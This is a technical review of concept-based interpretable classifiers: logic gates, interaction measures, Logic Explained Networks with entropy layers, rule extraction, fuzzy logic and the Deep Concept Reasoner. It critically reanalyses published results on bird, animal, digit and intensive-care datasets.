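Vemuri and colleagues attribute the gains to the relations between concepts that the gates capture, but there are reasons to doubt this. A neural network can represent any interaction between concepts, yet on CUB it did worse than the weighted sum. The largest gain came on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, where a language model had supplied one list of concepts per class. If the lists were distinct and the concept scores correct, a weighted sum would have been enough, so the gates probably helped the model handle uncertain concept scores or use information that had leaked into those scores.

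Random pairs of concepts worked as well as learned pairs. One published rule for CUB describes the grasshopper sparrow as having either a grey primary colour or an olive belly, but not both. If random pairs do equally well, many other rules could have replaced it.

The last column shows the results when they kept only AND, OR, the two constants, and the single concepts with their negations. They conclude that a variety of gates matters. But the weighted sum after the gates could rebuild XOR as a + b − 2ab from three of the remaining types, if it had enough units for that pair of concepts. The reduced model was also 12 points worse than the plain weighted sum on CUB, so part of the loss may come from training or from too few units. On a scene dataset with over 500 categories, the full version only matched the plain weighted sum, at about 85%.

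### Measuring interactions instead of assuming them

A weighted sum and a layer of gates both fix the possible interactions in advance. Quanshi Zhang and colleagues measure the ones that a trained network has. Their method divides an input into n parts, hides some of them by replacing them with a baseline value, and records the network's output. Let v(T) be the output when only the parts in the set T are visible. The AND score of a set S is

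I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

For two parts, the interaction is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither). Suppose a network gives "reed piper" a score of 0.9 when the legs and the wing are both visible, 0.1 for the legs alone, 0.2 for the wing alone and 0 for neither. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.6, so most of the evidence comes from having both parts. When v is a Boolean rule, the formula gives the coefficients of the rule's polynomial. For XOR, the coefficient of ab is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

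The OR score hides the parts in T instead of showing them:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(N \ T), summed over all subsets T of S

where N is the set of all parts. As the proof in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) makes explicit, this is the AND score with "hidden" and "visible" swapped. A second score is useful because an OR is long when written in products. "a OR b OR c" needs seven product terms but a single OR term. Li and Zhang therefore split the network's output into an AND share and an OR share. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) gives the criterion, which is to choose the split that minimises the sum of |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)| over all sets S.

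*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) sets two standards for such an explanation. It is faithful if, for all 2ⁿ ways of hiding some of an input's n parts, the interactions that remain active add up to the network's output. It is concise if only a few interactions are needed. Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve, because a sum of all the terms can reproduce any function, so the more interesting claim is that few terms matter. According to *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024), the number of interactions stronger than a threshold τ is of the order of n^κ/τ, and measured values of κ lie between 0.9 and 1.2. The number would therefore grow roughly in proportion to n, though the proof applies only to sufficiently trained networks that meet certain conditions.

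The parts are usually regions of an image or words of a sentence, not named concepts. In "it was raining cats and dogs outside", for example, the words "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" may together lead a network towards "heavy rain", and hiding any one of them removes the effect. We can read those words, but an interaction between four patches of a photograph has no name. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) acknowledges that no theory guarantees that interactions match human concepts.

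The formula doesn't require image regions, though. In a concept bottleneck model, one could switch named concepts on and off instead of hiding patches. Scoring all 6,216 pairs of CUB's 112 concepts would take 6,329 evaluations of the part of the model that predicts the class, which is quick. Scoring all sets of concepts would take 2¹¹² evaluations, or about 5 × 10³³.

### Why long conjunctions break

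A conjunction is true only if every one of its literals is. Suppose that each detector is right 95% of the time and that the detectors err independently. For an image that really fits the rule, the chance that all the literals come out right is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each literal:

| Literals in the conjunction | All detected correctly |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 112 | 0.3% |

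A rule that uses all of CUB's 112 concepts would therefore reject nearly every bird it describes. For the rule to accept 90% of those birds, each detector would have to be right 99.9% of the time.

Almost all errors of this kind are false rejections. A conjunction of ten concepts accepts a bird that lacks three of them only if exactly those three detectors are wrong and the other seven are right, which happens about once in 11,000 photographs. Relaxing the rule to "at least 8 of the 10" raises the acceptance of birds that have all ten from 60% to 99%, but it also raises the acceptance of birds that lack three to about 10%. Weighted sums tolerate errors similarly, since one wrong concept changes the total by only its own weight.

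Assuming that the detectors fail independently is pessimistic. If all ten fail on the same 5% of photographs, say the blurred ones, the conjunction is right 95% of the time. Detectors trained on voted labels seem to mostly recognise the species and then output its typical concepts, so they should also tend to be wrong together.

### Several simple formulas

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) compared the forms on the same concepts. In each model, one network predicts the concepts from the image, and another, the selector, picks one of M formulas for that image. The model then evaluates the chosen formula on the predicted concepts. They tried values of M from one to five.

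In the linear version, each formula is a set of weighted sums, one for each class. In the symbolic version, small neural networks first take the place of the formulas. An evolutionary search then looks for an expression that reproduces each network's output using only operations the user allows, and a final round of training adjusts the numbers in the expressions. For classification, the allowed operations were +, − and ×, so this version could find product terms by itself.

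A mixture of weighted sums can express functions that a single weighted sum can't, such as XOR. If b is present, the mixture uses 1 − a, and otherwise it uses a. Both formulas are linear because the selector captures the interaction between a and b.

De Santis and colleagues also tested two Boolean models that execute their rules. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) picks conjunctions from a small stored set, and the Deep Concept Reasoner composes new ones for each image. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The mixture uses two formulas, and CMR stores two rules per class. "Reduced" marks datasets from which De Santis and colleagues removed most of the concepts.

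| Dataset | Concepts | Concept accuracy (CMR) | Linear mixture | CMR | Deep Concept Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2, reduced | 9 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
| CUB, reduced | 22 | 95.8 | 68.4 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| AwA2 | 85 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 96.4 | 26.0 |
| CUB | 112 | 95.1 | 70.0 | 0.5 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 143 | 78.5 | 85.5 | 9.8 | 17.2 |

With few concepts, the Boolean models come close to the linear mixture's accuracy with much shorter formulas. On the reduced CUB, CMR's rules contain about 5,600 symbols in total, compared with 18,400 for the linear mixture. With over 100 concepts, the Boolean models' accuracy falls sharply. De Santis and colleagues describe the error as nearly 100% on both CUB and CIFAR-10, which fits CMR on CUB, but on CIFAR-10 the errors were 90% for CMR and 83% for the other Boolean model. CMR is only as accurate as random guessing on both datasets, which would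 be right one time in 200 on CUB and one time in ten on CIFAR-10.

They blame the conjunctions, since a single mispredicted concept makes the whole rule false. To check this, they trained the models on random subsets of the CUB and CIFAR-10 concepts. As the subsets grew, the Boolean models became less accurate and the weighted-sum models became more accurate. Extra concepts add information, so a model that could ignore the useless ones should not get worse. The experiment supports their account, but the Boolean models may also have become less accurate because longer conjunctions are harder to learn.

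If concept errors are independent, the predicted accuracy for CUB's 112 concepts at 95.1% is 0.4%, which agrees with the observed result. The same calculation gives predictions that are too low elsewhere. It predicts 39% for 22 concepts at 95.8%, where CMR reached 61%, and 68% for AwA2's 85 concepts at 99.5%, where CMR reached 96%. Either the errors cluster or the learned rules leave out many of the concepts.

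On AwA2, the Deep Concept Reasoner predicted concepts as accurately as CMR but classified only 26% of the animals correctly, and its accuracy varied widely between training runs. Errors in detecting concepts can hardly account for this, so something must also have gone wrong in how it learns or composes its rules.

The training method may also have made the problem worse. To limit leakage, De Santis and colleagues trained the class-predicting part of every model on the true concept labels, rounded to 0 or 1. Training therefore never exposed the Boolean models to wrong concept values, and did little to favor short conjunctions over long ones. Training on predicted concepts might have led the models to drop unreliable literals, but with more leakage.

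The same experiments suggest that interactions between concepts contribute little on these datasets. De Santis and colleagues also tried small neural networks in place of the formulas. With only one formula, so that the selector has nothing to choose, the comparison is:

| Dataset | One set of weighted sums | One neural network |
|---|---|---|
| AwA2, reduced | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| CUB, reduced | 54.6 | 56.1 |
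| AwA2 | 97.6 | 97.5 |
| CUB | 68.6 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.5 | 81.8 |

An unrestricted function of the concepts gains less than two points, as expected if nearly every class has a single pattern of concepts. The symbolic search could multiply concepts, but its formulas for the squirrel and the deer are plain weighted sums. The form of the function matters more when concepts are measurements. In pictures of a pendulum, where the task is to predict horizontal position from the concept, an angle θ, the search recovered almost exactly 8 sin θ + 10. Its average error was 0.33, compared with 3.04 for a single linear formula.

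On the reduced AwA2, adding a second formula raises the linear model from 74.2% to 97.3%. The neural network's result shows that a model can reach only about 75% from the nine concepts alone, so the other 23 points must come through the selector, which takes the image as input. If two animals share the same nine values, the selector can send one to the first formula and the other to the second. Several formulas can therefore compensate for missing concepts, as De Santis and colleagues say, but here only because the selector uses the image. A reader can see which formula the model used but not why, so on the reduced dataset the formulas leave out much of the reason for the decision. De Santis and colleagues list the selector's opacity as a limitation.

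### Letting a network predict and extracting the rule

In 2023 Ghosh and colleagues obtained results that seem to contradict the collapse on CUB. They compared two ways of predicting the class from the same concepts. One was the standard classifier of a concept bottleneck model. The other was a small network with an entropy layer, which learns to rely on a few concepts per class so that a readable rule can be extracted afterwards. They used two image networks, an older ResNet and a vision transformer. The scores are accuracies as fractions of 1:

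| Dataset and image network | Standard | Entropy layer |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| CUB, vision transformer | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| AwA2, ResNet | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| AwA2, vision transformer | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The model that yields logical rules did better on CUB, the dataset on which the Boolean models did very badly in 2026, and slightly worse on AwA2. When Ghosh and colleagues instead took the concepts from an already trained classifier, the entropy layer did better on both datasets, by two to four points.

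The results don't conflict, because CMR and the Deep Concept Reasoner predict by executing their rules, while Ghosh and colleagues extracted theirs from a network that makes the prediction itself. One wrong literal can decide the outcome of an executed conjunction, whereas a wrong concept score in the network shifts the total but leaves the other evidence in place. The 0.71 is therefore the network's accuracy. Running the extracted rules instead would make predictions sensitive to single wrong literals again, though less so if the entropy layer has kept the rules short.

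The gain on CUB also doesn't prove that the network found interactions. If the concepts were correct, a weighted sum would suffice for voted labels, so the six extra points with the ResNet may come from compensating for unreliable detectors or from leaked information. Changing the image network mattered much more than changing how the concepts combine. With the standard classifier, replacing the ResNet with the vision transformer raised accuracy on CUB from 0.65 to 0.86.

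## Training a concept network and extracting its rules

In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues used the entropy layer that Barbiero and colleagues had released as a preprint in 2021 and published in 2022. The layer is one way to build a Logic Explained Network (LEN), a small neural network that takes concept degrees as input and outputs a score for each class.

### Selecting a few concepts for each class

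Each class has its own entropy layer, because the concepts that identify a reed piper may be useless for a crow. In the layer, a vector of weights Wⱼ connects concept j to the hidden units. The concept's relevance is the L1 norm of that vector, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights:

γⱼ = ‖Wⱼ‖₁

A concept with relevance 0 can't affect the class. Relevance is a first approximation, as Barbiero and colleagues say, since a large weight may lead to a hidden unit that has no effect on the later layers.

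The softmax function then turns the relevances into shares that add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ)

A concept's share can grow only if others shrink. The temperature τ, which the user chooses, controls how unequal the shares are. At a very high temperature, all concepts get nearly the same share, and at a very low one, the most relevant concept gets almost everything.

Next, the layer divides every share by the largest, so that the top concept scores 1. It multiplies each concept's degree by its rescaled score and passes the result to the hidden units. A mask marks the concepts that score at least 0.5, and only these may appear in the rule.

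Suppose that training the reed piper's layer at τ = 1 ends with these relevances:

| Concept | Relevance | Share | Rescaled score | In the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey legs (c₁) | 3.0 | 0.51 | 1 | yes |
| Wing bars (c₂) | 2.8 | 0.42 | 0.82 | yes |
| Streaked breast (c₃) | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | no |
| Long tail (c₄) | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.06 | no |

The sum in the softmax formula cancels when the layer divides by the largest share, so the rescaled score is exp((γⱼ − γ_max)/τ). The layer therefore keeps a concept if its relevance is within τ × ln 2 (about 0.69τ) of the highest. With the same relevances, the layer would keep only grey legs at a temperature of 0.25 and all four concepts at 5. Barbiero and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 on two of their datasets and 5 on the other two.

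### The entropy penalty

The mask is useful only if training opens a gap between the concepts a class needs and the rest. Barbiero and colleagues therefore add the entropy of the shares to the training objective:

loss = prediction loss + λ Σᵢ H(αⁱ), with H(α) = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

Here i runs over the classes, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The entropy is 0 when one concept has the entire share. It is 0.69 for two equal shares, 0.95 in the reed piper example and 1.39 for four equal shares. In the experiments λ was between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, so the penalty probably matters most when several sets of concepts predict the class about equally well.

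An L1 penalty on the weights is the more common way to make a network use few inputs. To compare the two penalties, Barbiero and colleagues trained networks on eight rows with four inputs, where one class was the XOR of x₁ and x₂. With the L1 penalty, the entropy layer still gave x₃ a score of about 0.99 for that class. With the entropy penalty, the network stopped using the unneeded inputs. This is probably because L1 shrinks all the relevances, whereas the scores depend on the gaps between them, so inputs with small but similar relevances are all kept.

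The paper describes x₃ as uncorrelated with the class, which isn't quite right. In its table, x₃ is 1 only in rows where the class is absent, so x₃ is a redundant clue. This makes the result slightly more impressive, because the network could have used x₃.

In a tutorial for their software library, Barbiero and colleagues give an easier test of the same ability. They add 100 inputs that are always 0 to the XOR problem, and the extracted formula still has only four literals. The test is easier because an input that is always 0 contributes nothing to any prediction, so giving it large weights would not reduce the training error.

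A stronger penalty doesn't reliably shorten the formulas. When Barbiero and colleagues varied λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and τ from 4 to 6 on one dataset, the average length stayed between 1.6 and 3.3 literals, with no clear trend.

### From observed images to a formula

After training, the extraction procedure runs a set of images through the network. For each image it rounds the surviving concepts and the network's output at 0.5, and it stacks the results in a table. Barbiero and colleagues call this an empirical truth table, because the rows come from data and can repeat or be missing. For the reed piper, five photographs might give:

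| Photograph | Grey legs | Wing bars | Network output | Rounded concepts | Rounded output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Each row with output 1 yields one conjunction. Photographs 1 and 2 yield the same one, c₁ ∧ ¬c₂, and no other row is positive. The class-level rule is therefore:

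grey_legs ∧ ¬wing_bars ↔ reed_piper

When extraction produces several different conjunctions, the procedure ranks them by support, the number of images for which a conjunction is true. It then joins them with OR, starting with the highest-ranked, for as long as this improves the formula's accuracy on validation images.

Suppose the mask had also kept the streaked breast, and that 100 of the 1,000 photographs in the validation set show reed pipers. A formula that rejects every photograph starts at 90% accuracy.

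| Conjunction | Reed pipers it matches | Other birds it matches | Accuracy after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey_legs ∧ ¬wing_bars ∧ streaked_breast | 58 | 0 | 95.8% |
| grey_legs ∧ ¬wing_bars ∧ ¬streaked_breast | 39 | 0 | 99.7% |
| ¬grey_legs ∧ wing_bars ∧ streaked_breast | 3 | 4 | 99.6% |

The procedure keeps the first two conjunctions and drops the last, which describes the juveniles.

The Quine-McCluskey algorithm can then shorten the result without changing its meaning. It merges pairs of conjunctions that differ only in whether one literal is negated, such as streaked_breast and ¬streaked_breast, and drops that literal. When no more can be merged, it picks the fewest remaining conjunctions that together cover all the original ones. Here, one merge gives the rule grey_legs ∧ ¬wing_bars again.

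### Where the rule and the network disagree

Barbiero and colleagues write the class-level rule with a double arrow and state it for all combinations of the selected concepts, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the rule holds as stated.

A formula built from accepted rows rejects every combination that no image showed, even if the network would accept it. Ciravegna and colleagues' rule for the least flycatcher has ten literals, so its concepts can combine in 1,024 ways. If the detectors reproduced CUB's voted labels exactly, the 200 species would produce at most 200 of these combinations. They acknowledge that they assume their formulas carry over to unseen combinations.

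Different networks can give different rules for the same task. In one experiment with handwritten digits, the ten concepts are "zero" to "nine", and the task is to tell even digits from odd ones. The entropy network's rule for "even" is an OR of five conjunctions, one for each even digit, with ten literals in each. Barbiero and colleagues say that only their method found the correct rule, which they write as zero ⊕ two ⊕ four ⊕ six ⊕ eight. Ciravegna and colleagues tested another kind of LEN, which gave ¬one ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬nine.

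All three formulas are correct when exactly one digit is present. If the detector finds no digit, the formula with five negations accepts the image as even and the other two reject it. If it finds both a three and an eight in a smudged image, only the XOR formula accepts it. So the entropy network's rule agrees with the XOR rule on the ten single-digit rows but not on every input, and the much shorter formula is just as correct on those ten rows.

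Rounding can also put images that the network classifies differently into the same row. A sixth photograph, with degrees of 0.55 for grey legs and 0.45 for wing bars, would fall in the same row as photograph 1 even if the network gave it a score of 0.04. The extraction takes a conjunction from every positive row, so one accepted image makes its combination a candidate even if the network rejects most images that share it. Barbiero and colleagues note this problem and suggest splitting a concept into finer ones, which here could mean "faint wing bars" and "strong wing bars", but this requires new labels and detectors.

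Aggregation adds further disagreements between the rule and the network. In the example above, the network uses the unrounded degrees and may well accept the three juveniles and reject the four other birds, while the final rule rejects all seven. Barbiero and colleagues also define a formula's accuracy as how well it identifies the true class. Suppose the network wrongly accepts a dozen sparrows that share one combination of concepts. The conjunction for that combination would describe the network correctly but lower the accuracy, so the procedure would leave it out. Someone reading the rule to find the classifier's mistakes could therefore miss these errors.

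The mask applies only to the table, so the rule also omits concepts that still affect the prediction. If the streaked breast had a relevance of 2.3, its rescaled score would be 0.497 and it could not appear in the rule. But the hidden units would still receive it at about half strength, with more than a third of the weight of grey legs.

Because every class has its own layer and its own table, the rules for opposite classes can also contradict each other. On the intensive-care data, Barbiero and colleagues extracted these two:

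recover ↔ ¬liver_disease ∧ ¬stroke ∧ ¬malignancy

not_recover ↔ malignancy ∨ (high_age ∧ ¬normal_first_day_fluids)

A younger patient with a stroke but no malignancy satisfies neither rule. An old patient with none of the three illnesses and an abnormal amount of fluids satisfies both. The network itself gives the patient a score for each class and predicts the class with the higher score.

### The 2021 experiments

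Barbiero and colleagues tested the entropy network on four tasks. The first is to predict which intensive-care patients recover, using records from MIMIC-II. The second is to identify electoral democracies using V-Dem's political indicators, which cover 202 countries since 1789. The other two are image tasks, classifying MNIST digits as even or odd and identifying bird species in CUB.

They compared the network with decision trees and with Bayesian rule lists, which collect frequent combinations of features and then select an ordered list of if-then rules from them. In the table, "formula score" is the extracted formula's average F1 score, which balances false detections against missed ones. "Literals" is the length of the formula, and consistency measures how often the same concepts return when training is repeated on different parts of the data. All values except length are percentages.

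| Dataset | Method | Classifier accuracy | Formula score | Literals | Fidelity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | Entropy network | 79.1 | 66.9 | 3.5 | 79.1 | 28.8 |
| MIMIC-II | Decision tree | 77.5 | 69.2 | 66.6 | 100 | 40.5 |
| MIMIC-II | Rule list | 76.4 | 70.6 | 57.7 | 100 | 30.5 |
| V-Dem | Entropy network | 94.5 | 89.9 | 3.1 | 90.9 | 46.3 |
| V-Dem | Decision tree | 85.6 | 85.5 | 30.2 | 100 | 72.0 |
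| V-Dem | Rule list | 91.2 | 91.2 | 145.7 | 100 | 73.3 |
| MNIST | Entropy network | 99.8 | 99.6 | 50.0 | 99.6 | 100 |
| MNIST | Decision tree | 99.8 | 99.7 | 47.5 | 100 | 41.7 |
| MNIST | Rule list | 99.8 | 99.8 | 1,352.3 | 100 | 100 |
| CUB | Entropy network | 93.0 | 95.2 | 3.7 | 99.9 | 35.5 |
| CUB | Decision tree | 81.6 | 89.4 | 45.9 | 100 | 21.5 |
| CUB | Rule list | 90.8 | 96.0 | 8.9 | 100 | 42.9 |

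The entropy network classified at least as well as both alternatives on every dataset. It also came within 0.2 points of an ordinary neural network or beat it, so restricting the concepts barely reduced performance. Its formulas are far shorter than those of the alternatives, except on MNIST.

The formulas extracted from the entropy network were less accurate than the rule lists' formulas on all four datasets, but they were shorter and faster to produce. Training on CUB took under three minutes for the entropy network and about three days for the rule lists.

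The comparison also favours the entropy network in some respects. Barbiero and colleagues tuned the network's settings on validation data but left the rule lists at their default settings, because tuning them would have taken too long. They also limited the height of the decision trees to keep the rules short, which may have made the trees less accurate.

The columns for models and their formulas use different measures, so scores can only be compared within a column. A decision tree's formula makes exactly the same decisions as the tree, yet their scores differ by almost eight points on CUB and by eight in the other direction on MIMIC-II. The CUB scores of 95.2 for the formulas and 93.0 for the network they summarise therefore don't show that the formulas are better.

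The 99.9% fidelity on CUB also needs careful interpretation, because the definition doesn't specify how to average over the 200 species. If fidelity counts yes-or-no decisions about a single species, a formula that rejects every photograph agrees with a perfect classifier about 99.5% of the time. MIMIC-II doesn't have this problem, and there the formula disagrees with the network on about one patient in five.

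The accuracy on CUB is surprisingly high, possibly because the concept detector had been trained on some of the test photographs. Barbiero and colleagues used a small image network trained from scratch and got 93% of the species right, whereas the standard network of Koh and colleagues reached 82.5% and the entropy layer of Ghosh and colleagues reached 71% with a ResNet. The later figures are a safer guide to how well the method works on birds.

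The entropy network was less consistent than the rule lists on every dataset except MNIST, and it was also less consistent than the trees on MIMIC-II and V-Dem. Barbiero and colleagues place it close behind rule lists on consistency, but that holds on average only because of MNIST, where every run of the network used all ten digits.

Low consistency is expected on CUB because all birds of a species share their labels. Many small sets of attributes are then enough to identify a species, and the penalty makes the network use just one of them. For example, the rule for the black-billed cuckoo is "grey legs and brown crown". This rule may separate the cuckoo from the 199 other species in the dataset, but many birds outside it also fit the rule.

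### Other ways to prune a concept network

Ciravegna and colleagues tested three other LENs, which differ in how they discard concepts.

The ψ network (psi) limits every unit, including the hidden ones, to a few inputs. One can then write a formula for each unit and substitute the formulas into one another until only concepts remain. This severe pruning gave poor explanations, with formula scores of 76% on CUB and 66% on MNIST.

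The μ network (mu) prunes only concepts. Halfway through training, it removes every concept whose outgoing weights have an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) below half the largest, then continues training without them. The removed concepts can no longer influence a prediction, whereas in the entropy network a pruned concept can still do so without appearing in the rule.

The ReLU network removes nothing, but for any one image its hidden units either output 0 or behave linearly, so the network reduces to a weighted sum of the concepts, followed by the output function. The extraction keeps the concepts with the largest weights in that sum. These weights can change from image to image, and so can the selected concepts, which makes the class-level formulas long, at about 61 literals on CUB.

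The μ network makes an instructive comparison with the entropy network, because the two papers report the same results for trees and rule lists:

| Dataset | Network | Classifier accuracy | Formula score | Literals | Fidelity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | Entropy | 79.1 | 66.9 | 3.5 | 79.1 | 28.8 |
| MIMIC-II | μ | 80.0 | 71.8 | 15.8 | 88.4 | 71.4 |
| CUB | Entropy | 93.0 | 95.2 | 3.7 | 99.9 | 35.5 |
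| CUB | μ | 92.2 | 93.7 | 14.7 | 95.2 | 76.9 |

The μ network's formulas are about four times as long as the entropy network's, and they are more than twice as consistent on both datasets. The entropy network's formulas therefore seem to be short partly because it chooses arbitrarily among equally good concepts. For example, its printed rule for the black-footed albatross has six literals and the μ network's has ten, but the two rules share only a solid wing pattern and an upper tail that isn't grey.

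Ciravegna and colleagues also trained LENs to imitate a separate classifier on MIMIC-II, but these results look unreliable. The μ network matched the other classifier on 79.4% of patients, yet its formula reportedly agreed with that classifier on 88.4%. The μ network that classified patients directly has the same 88.4% figure, with the same margin of error, and the same formula score, length and consistency. This may be a copying error.

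A more practical use of the formulas is detecting manipulated images. An attacker can slightly alter a photograph of a bird so that a network predicts the wrong species. If the same network also predicts the bird's attributes, the formulas can expose a mismatch between attributes and species, and the system can reject the photograph. Rejecting such photographs raised accuracy under attack for all three kinds of LEN. However, the attack tested targeted only the species prediction, so an attacker who also changed the predicted attributes might escape detection.

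### What later work kept, and the current software

In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues kept the entropy layer but used it in several networks, each handling a different subset of the images. The original group moved on to other designs. Their library's page now lists two of these, Concept Embedding Models (2022) and the Deep Concept Reasoner (2023), ahead of LENs. The Deep Concept Reasoner executes its rules, but it still gathers class-level rules from single examples. The tutorial by Barbiero and colleagues lists each of these rules with the number of images it explains, which is similar to the support of a conjunction in a LEN.

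That library, PyTorch Explain, contains the entropy layer and the extraction procedure. In its *Logic explanations for entropy-based LENs*, the function that explains a class has a default limit of three explanations, and simplification is off by default. If the limit works as its name suggests, the default rule for "even" would omit two of the five even digits.

The library's page lists 1.5.1 as the latest version and still has a paper for a 2023 conference marked "recently accepted", so development has probably slowed or stopped. In 2025, several of the same researchers, including Barbiero and Ciravegna, released PyC (PyTorch Concepts), a broader library for concept-based models that also covers probabilistic and causal ones. PyC is under active development, but its latest version is 1.0.0a7, an early test release, according to pepy.tech's *pytorch-concepts*, and its developers warn that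 parts of the interface may still change. Its documentation lists a function named logic_rule_explanations, but the older library remains the natural choice for repeating the 2021 experiments.

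## Building a classifier that decides by its rules

The rules that Barbiero and colleagues extracted from their intensive-care network in 2021 disagreed with it on about one patient in five. If a classifier decides by executing a rule, the two can't disagree, because the rule's truth value is the decision. When such a classifier misclassifies a bird, the error must be in the rule or in the concept values, and a reader can inspect both. But a neural network usually still does at least part of the work of producing the rule.

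### Logic with degrees of truth

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, makes small changes to the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. A rule that is only ever true or false gives it nothing to go on, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the answer as it was. Fuzzy logic fixes this by allowing truth values anywhere between 0 and 1. The polynomials for NOT, AND and OR also work for these values, and using them this way is called product logic. Gödel logic keeps 1 − a for NOT but changes the other two:

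| | Product logic | Gödel logic |
|---|---|---|
| a AND b | ab | min(a, b) |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | max(a, b) |

Both agree with ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1. Take the adult reed piper with a shadow across its wing, whose degrees are 0.92 for grey legs, 0.60 for wing bars and 0.71 for a streaked breast. The two versions evaluate its class rule like this:

| Part of the rule | Product logic | Gödel logic |
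|---|---|---|
| grey_legs ∧ ¬wing_bars | 0.92 × 0.40 = 0.37 | min(0.92, 0.40) = 0.40 |
| ¬grey_legs ∧ wing_bars ∧ streaked_breast | 0.08 × 0.60 × 0.71 = 0.03 | min(0.08, 0.60, 0.71) = 0.08 |
| The two joined with OR | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Both results are below 0.5, so the prediction is still "other bird", but the classifier can now learn from the mistake. Lowering wing bars from 0.60 to 0.59 raises the result by about 0.01 in either version, so gradient descent will adjust the wing-bar detector to output a lower degree for this photograph. Only the wing bars affect the result here in Gödel logic, while all three concepts affect it in product logic.

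Product logic penalises long conjunctions. Ten literals with a degree of 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, so the conjunction comes out false although each literal is clearly true. Gödel logic takes the minimum instead, which is still 0.9. Both logics also break some laws of ordinary logic. "Streaked breast or no streaked breast" should always be true, but when "streaked breast" has a degree of 0.71, the statement is worth 0.79 in product logic and 0.71 in Gödel logic. Shortening a rule with an algorithm designed for true-or-false logic can therefore change the rule's value.

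### A new rule for each image

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, which writes a fresh conjunction for every image and class. It receives each concept in two forms: a degree c, and an embedding, which is a vector that can hold more detail about the concept in that image. Two small networks per class take the embedding as input. One outputs the concept's role φ, near 1 for a plain literal and near 0 for a negated one. The other outputs its relevance ψ. The model then evaluates the rule on the degrees, using Gödel logic:

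ℓᵢ = min{max(1 − φᵢ, cᵢ), max(1 − cᵢ, φᵢ)}

ŷ = minᵢ max(1 − ψᵢ, ℓᵢ)

The value ℓᵢ is high when the role and the degree agree. In the second formula, an irrelevant concept gets a value near 1, so it can't pull the minimum down. For an adult reed piper in good light, the numbers might be:

| Concept | Degree c | Role φ | Relevance ψ | Literal ℓ | max(1 − ψ, ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey legs | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
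| Wing bars | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Streaked breast | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Long tail | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The smallest value in the last column is 0.90, so the model assigns "reed piper", and the rule it shows is grey_legs ∧ ¬wing_bars.

The relevance comes from a competition between the concepts. If γᵢ is the logarithm of concept i's softmax share and γ̄ is the average of these logarithms, then

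ψᵢ = σ(γᵢ − τγ̄)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the user sets τ. At τ = 1 the softmax denominator cancels, and a concept is relevant if its raw score is above average. A rule could then never use all the concepts (barring ties), which rules out XOR. For XOR and two other artificial tasks, Barbiero and colleagues set τ to 100. With only two or three concepts, the formula then makes practically every concept relevant, and the learned rules for these tasks do use all of them. Those experiments therefore can't show whether the model is able to leave out concepts it doesn't need.

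The most convincing result comes from adding handwritten digits. The model was trained on pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum. It got 97.4% of the sums right, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that had the rules of addition built in. The rules it produced for 10,000 training pairs included all 100 correct ones, such as "a nine and an eight, therefore 17", and one wrong one (3 + 6 = 8), which came from a single example. But the researchers had to work out afterwards which of the model's concepts stood for which digit.

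Elsewhere the Deep Concept Reasoner beat decision trees and logistic regression on concept degrees by up to about 25% in AUROC. Barbiero and colleagues report that its lead is largest where the embeddings contain information that the degrees lack, which should worry anyone who wants to read the rules. In one such task, each of two concepts records whether an arrow points roughly the same way as a fixed reference arrow, and the model has to decide whether the two arrows point roughly the same way as each other. The two concepts aren't enough to determine this. To do better than they allow, a model has to write different rules for images with the same concept values. For example, when both concepts are present in two images, it might write c₁ ∧ c₂ for one and c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ for the other. It evaluates each rule correctly, but the reason for the different answers is in the embeddings, which people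 can't read.

One can describe a whole class by rounding the rules for all training images and joining them with OR. Barbiero and colleagues treat the result as an approximation, since a new image may get a rule that no training image had. The individual rules can also be long. When the task was to predict which molecules cause mutations, they averaged about 14 literals, compared with 5 for a decision tree.

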